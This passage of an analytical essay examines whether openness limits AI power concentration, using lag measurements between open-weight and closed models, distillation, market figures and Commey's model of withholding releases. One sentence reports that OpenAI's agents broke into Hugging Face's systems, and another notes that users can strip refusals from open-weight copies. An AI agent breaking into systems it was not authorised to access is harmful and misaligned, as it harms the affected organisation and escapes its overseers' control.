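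Scale-dependent progress also weakens an assumption behind openness, that a published algorithm helps everyone equally. Gundlach and his colleagues estimate that better algorithms have improved efficiency 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest. If those rates continued for five years, the gap in effective compute between a large developer and a small one would grow 13-fold, even if both used the same public algorithms and neither bought more chips. Publishing would still prevent a large developer from gaining a secret lead over other large ones. But it would help universities and small countries less, and a small group would be less likely to build very capable AI cheaply with one clever idea.

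The binding constraint can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth to come in spurts, because AI is better at improving some parts of the process than others. Suppose two steps each use half the compute in a training run, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Total compute use falls by almost half, but no further improvement to that step can make the whole run twice as efficient as it was originally. Progress then slows until AI learns to improve the other step or the laboratory gets more chips.

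The first spurts of progress will probably come where results take little compute to check, such as in making trained models run faster. New model designs take much more compute to test, and progress on them may continue to depend on hardware. Each spurt could therefore give a laboratory a large lead, but only until the others made the same improvements.

A company could still turn a temporary software lead into a lasting hardware lead. A better model brings in more revenue and investment, which the company can use to buy more chips, and those chips help it build the next model. This loop is slower than the software loop, and local politics can slow it further. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from The Economist, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

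Outsiders may not notice when the balance shifts towards software, because the companies hold the necessary figures. Cunningham and his colleagues ask laboratories to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Publishing these figures would give governments and rival companies some warning that a lead was about to grow, while revealing little about how to build a better model. However, a company that expected to pull ahead would have the least reason to publish them.

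## What open-weight models have done to the gap

In 2026, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models, according to most tests. People can use closed models only through their developers or approved partners. AI companies keep most figures about their own research private, but outsiders can measure the lag by testing the models they release.

### What developers give away

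When a company calls a model "open", it nearly always means anyone may download the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists 16 notable open releases. None came with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is typical. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, Z.ai lets anyone use the weights, even commercially, but did not disclose the model's training data and methods. One exception is a public consortium in Switzerland, which Mozilla says trained a national model on public supercomputers and published the weights, the data and the training code.

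A person with a model's weights can run it, study its inner workings and adapt it with further training. They cannot see how the developer chose the training data or which experiments failed, and they would need both this knowledge and a great deal of compute to build a better model. Open weights therefore do more to equalise the use of today's models than the ability to build the next one.

Open-weight models still give other developers some help. The weights reveal a model's architecture, and many open developers also publish papers about their methods. Z.ai, for example, built GLM-5.2 with a modified version of a technique from its competitor DeepSeek. But not everyone can make equal use of open models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and adapting the largest open models takes substantial compute and expertise.

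### How far behind open models are

Using its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This rule is generous because it requires only that the open model might be as good. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

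The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested models' hacking skills on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The models also attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On the longer attack, it got as far as a model almost seven months older.

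The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached similar results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete, but gave few details of its method. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports the newest figure, the result for GLM-5.3 on a separate index of cyber skills in October.

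| Test | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| General capability, GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | 6 months |
| Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | 4 months |
| Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 (AISI) | Almost 7 months |
| Length of task completed (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |

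It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI found a lag of six to ten months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, and the lag it measures has since narrowed. Epoch AI's general measure of the gap has widened, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. In Mozilla's fitted trends, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. None of the other measurements supports this, so the fitted trends are probably a poor guide to the future.

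Public benchmarks also understate the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models optimise more aggressively for well-known tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent in CAISI's assessment and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 93. On a software test that CAISI has never published, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview 80. The gap is smaller on the science questions partly because both models are close to the maximum score. But *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compares public with private benchmarks, also finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post cautions that outside companies which host open models for such tests may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

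#### What a lag in months leaves out

These measurements show how long ago a closed model reached the level that open models have now. Open models may take a quite different amount of time to reach the level of today's best closed model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on one popular index, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time already scored 60. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

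The gap can still be large. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. It scored 32 percent on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged 76 percent. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

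Tests of open models, like public rankings of closed ones, exclude models that developers have not released. Epoch AI notes that leading closed companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, for profit or to keep competitors from learning about them. If a company holds each new model back for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and an open developer publishes at once, a public lag of four months means a real lag of 11. At recent rates of progress, that raises the leader's advantage in effective compute from 2.2-fold to about 8-fold.

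Open developers have begun to hold models back as well. Axios reported in August 2026 (*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*) that Z.ai was at first giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments. By October, Epoch AI was ranking it as the top open-weight model, so the delay appears to have been short.

### How open developers keep up

Open developers stay this close with far less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. A tenfold difference in effective compute corresponds to about a year of recent progress, but the measured lag is about half that or less. The comparison is rough because spending on compute also covers experiments and serving customers, but something must still be making up much of the difference.

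Poorer laboratories with few chips probably do not innovate faster than richer ones, according to Epoch AI's essay. DeepSeek has invented techniques that others now use, and its shortage of chips gives it a strong reason to look for efficient methods. But richer laboratories can test more ideas and attract more of the best people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

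Richer developers can also copy published research, so copying does little to offset a tenfold difference in compute. Even a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it.

A company can reveal useful information without publishing its method, because a product shows that something is possible. Several competitors released similar models within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with little public information to work from.

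Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them. Some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI, but many others have moved from universities to the richest laboratories, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Overall, this movement probably does not favour open developers.

#### Training on a competitor's model

A developer can also train its own model on a large number of answers from a stronger model, a technique loosely called distillation. The stronger model can be open or closed. DeepSeek used its R1 model to improve several sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond. The largest of the retrained Qwen models scored 62 percent, and the smallest, with about a twentieth as many parameters, scored 34 percent. Distillation therefore helped, but the size of the model being trained limited how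 much it gained.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, a practice known as distillation. Epoch AI's essay suggests MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (pieces of words) from Claude, while about 4 billion from DeepSeek's R1 have been enough to pass on much of its reasoning ability to other models. Its author guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation can make a developer's compute go several times as far. He thinks it is the most convincing single explanation for how poorer laboratories keep up, though not enough to cancel a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

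Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, later made a similar accusation about Kimi K3. The Decoder points out that distillation would explain why the model does well on general tests but badly on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few good examples. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the hardest attacks require more ability than Kimi K3 has.

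#### How much openness explains

Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes, but the narrow gap could exist without much openness. If, to use an invented figure, distillation made an open developer's compute four times as effective, a tenfold compute disadvantage would shrink to 2.5-fold, which is equivalent to almost five months of progress. That is within the range of the measured lags, and it would require only that the leading companies sell access to their models.

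Openness probably does more to keep the followers close to one another than to keep them close to the leaders. Z.ai can build on DeepSeek's methods and Alibaba's customers can benefit from R1, so a good idea at one open developer soon reaches the others. But the leading American companies publish little about their newest methods, so published research cannot be the main way those methods spread.

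The narrow gap is less dependable than it looks, because a leader that expected to pull far ahead could stop selling its best model or sell it only to a few trusted customers. Doing so would reduce its revenue but deprive competitors of perhaps their best means of catching up.

### Who uses open models, and what power it gives them

In a 2026 survey of about 1,400 software developers by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. However, developers were 12 percentage points less likely to get an open model into a working product than a closed one. They cited the cost of infrastructure or compute as a difficulty more often than any other.

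Mozilla also gives figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. In August 2026, eight of its ten most-used models by number of tokens had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. On 3 August, DeepSeek overtook Google in number of requests, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place. These figures cover only traffic through OpenRouter, so they leave out most Claude users, for example, as well as organisations that run open models on their own machines.

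Open models' share of tokens overstates their share of spending, because they are cheap. If they handled 60 percent of all tokens at a tenth of the price of closed models, they would receive only 13 percent of the spending. Download counts are an even poorer guide, since one copy might serve a single hobbyist or a million customers.

Users of open models gain independence from the developer. Once they have downloaded a model, nobody can withdraw it, change it without their consent or read what they ask it. When DeepSeek more than doubled its prices for generated text in August 2026, customers who used its open-weight models could look for another company to host the same weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. In a country whose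 ruler controlled the strongest closed AI, an opposition party could still get advice from an open model that he could not switch off.

But independence does not bring equal power. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. A ministry with 1,000 such chips could run only one copy of the same model for every 1,700 that OpenAI could run. Most users own no suitable chips and have to rent them, often from the few large cloud companies that own most of the world's supply. They could use a smaller model instead, but according to Mozilla, the best open model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top score on a leading index, and the best for a single chip scores 23 points below.

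### What companies and governments want

On 24 July 2026, while the American government was considering a ban on Chinese open models, a group of companies published a letter defending open weights. Reports differ on who signed it because the list kept growing. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the earliest version and has 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Hugging Face. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) reports that OpenAI was on the longer list Microsoft posted. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives a total of 235 names by 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an August copy of the same letter, also includes Google, Amazon and SpaceX. Anthropic is missing from both versions. The government did not impose the ban.

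The signatories argue that competition keeps the gains from AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". They also say that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They concede that a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

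Many of the letter's signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers. If models are free, customers have more money left for hardware. Bostrom described this incentive when he observed that companies may share an idea that makes their other products more valuable. Open weights, which the signatories present as a remedy for concentration, therefore also strengthen the companies that own most of the compute. Signing required very little of the closed developers on the list, since the letter contains no request to release a model.

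Meta has argued for openness for both public-interest and self-interested reasons. Mark Zuckerberg warned about concentration in August 2026, and he argued in a 2024 essay that a community of outside developers would help improve Meta's models.

#### The case for limits

According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), Anthropic wants the rules to become stricter as models become more capable, with stronger testing, safeguards and security required once a model crosses a defined level of danger. OpenAI supported something similar in 2023, when it told the US Senate that the most capable models should require registration or a licence. It has since released two open-weight models, after testing what they could do when deliberately retrained for harm.

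The main reason to limit open-weight releases is that they are permanent. The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, ban some of them and repair its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies on other people's computers, and users can make those copies stop refusing dangerous requests. In October 2026, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A critic quoted by The Next Web argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, since a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week.

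Anthropic also has a commercial interest in limits, because open models undercut its prices. One long attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with a Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. This commercial interest does not make Anthropic's argument wrong. AISI, which does not sell models, also calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

#### Chinese motives

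Z.ai gave its reasons in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation (Tse et al.). The two organisations say that open weights spread the ability to develop, govern and benefit from AI beyond "a small set of powerful countries and labs", and let poorer countries adapt models to their own languages. They also list the risks of misuse in detail, but leave out loss of control over AI on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse.

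Commercial motives probably matter at least as much. A company with few chips cannot serve the whole world, but it can become well known if others run its models. After DeepSeek's R1 succeeded, the Chinese company Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and named DeepSeek as a reason. The same motives could lead companies to close their models again. CAISI reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a stock market value of $65 billion in July 2026, so its shareholders must expect it to earn far more. Alibaba has already shown signs of keeping more of its models closed.

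Governments have mixed aims too. Commey describes a Chinese policy of supporting domestic models, compute and open-source communities, and an American policy of supporting open weights at home, even as the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. China has a reason to favor open models, because they make other countries less dependent on American companies.

### Whom withholding delays

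Commey asks in a paper who is actually delayed when a developer withholds a model. Supporters of withholding often say it will slow down dangerous actors, but a foreign intelligence agency might steal the weights, train on the model's outputs or use a similar model from another country. The volunteers who maintain a piece of free software may have none of these options.

In Commey's model, a laboratory has finished an AI system that can help with both attack and defence. It has four choices:

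- Control access permanently.
- Give selected defenders a head start, then publish the weights.
- Publish the weights immediately with safeguards.
- Publish them with almost no safeguards.

If the laboratory restricts access, sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ_S per year and defenders at a rate of λ_D. The chance that a group with rate λ still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If the system adds q to the abilities of anyone who has it, immediate release therefore raises a group's expected ability at that date by

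q × e^(−λt).

Commey's illustrative rates of finding a substitute are 0.95 per year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. After one year of restriction, adversaries have a 61 percent chance of having found one, and defenders 50 percent. Release would have added 0.39q to adversaries' abilities and 0.50q to defenders', so restriction holds defenders back more.

The result reverses at other rates. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of only 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, release adds 0.82q to the adversaries and 0.22q to the defenders, so restriction holds back adversaries more than defenders, as its supporters hope. Restriction also works well against opportunists, such as petty criminals, who would gain nearly the full q from release because they have almost no other way to get such a system.

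A head start for defenders helps only if they put the system to use before adversaries find a substitute and before the weights come out. If defenders do so at a rate of μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ)).

At the main parameter values in Commey's model, where defender speed (μ) is 2.5, a one-year head start works about 70 percent of the time. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ_S = 4), it works 11 percent of the time, and a longer head start hardly helps.

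To compare the four policies, Commey weighs the benefits of wider access against the harm done by opportunists and a penalty for publishing weights that nobody can recall. He tries 2,048 combinations of values. Publishing with safeguards is best in 44 percent of them, a head start in 31 percent, permanent control in 18 percent and publishing almost without safeguards in 7 percent. He warns that these percentages are not probabilities. Permanent control is best in 32 percent of cases when he allows a wider range of values, and in only 8 percent when he uses a narrower one.

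The model assumes that a substitute is either good enough or useless, that the laboratory keeps its word, and that each group finds its substitute independently. The last assumption fits poorly with what happened in 2026, because when Z.ai or Moonshot publishes a model, attackers and defenders get it on the same day. If an adequate open substitute always appears four to seven months after a closed model, withholding the closed model delays everyone without another source by about that long. After that, whoever uses the open one faster has the advantage. This favours giving defenders a short head start over trying to keep permanent control, provided the defenders act quickly.

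Commey's model also starts from a finished AI system, so it does not cover the race to build the next one. Its logic still applies to the distribution of power. Withholding a system does little to restrain rich states and companies that can find substitutes, and it leaves those without such means further behind.

### What the record says about Bostrom's prediction

Bostrom predicted that openness would make one dominant actor less likely. No company or state dominated the others in late 2026, but this is only a weak test of his argument, because the leading developers had become much more secretive and were still close to one another. He expected the gap to narrow because leaders would publish their methods, but in 2026 most open models came from followers, and the leaders could add that work to their own.

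His claim about benefits has better support than his claim about a singleton. Open weights limit how long one company can be the only supplier of a given level of AI, recently to about half a year. This makes it hard to charge monopoly prices for anything but the newest capabilities. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", since closed ones keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Closed developers therefore have a modest form of dominance as long as progress continues at its present pace.

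If AI research sped up tenfold, however, a six-month lag would equal five years of progress at the old rate. The lag might also grow, because the leader would have good reason to stop selling its best model. Everyone else would then have the second-best AI, through open weights, and too few chips to run much of it. Open weights might help people resist a leader that was only slightly ahead, but they offer little protection once that lead has become large.

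The supply of open models also depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese. If the Chinese government ordered those companies to stop releasing weights, or they decided to keep their best models for paying customers, the existing copies would survive but would be out of date within a year. For now, China's interest in weakening American companies helps keep strong models free for everyone, including people in countries with no AI industry. That interest could disappear if a Chinese company took the lead.
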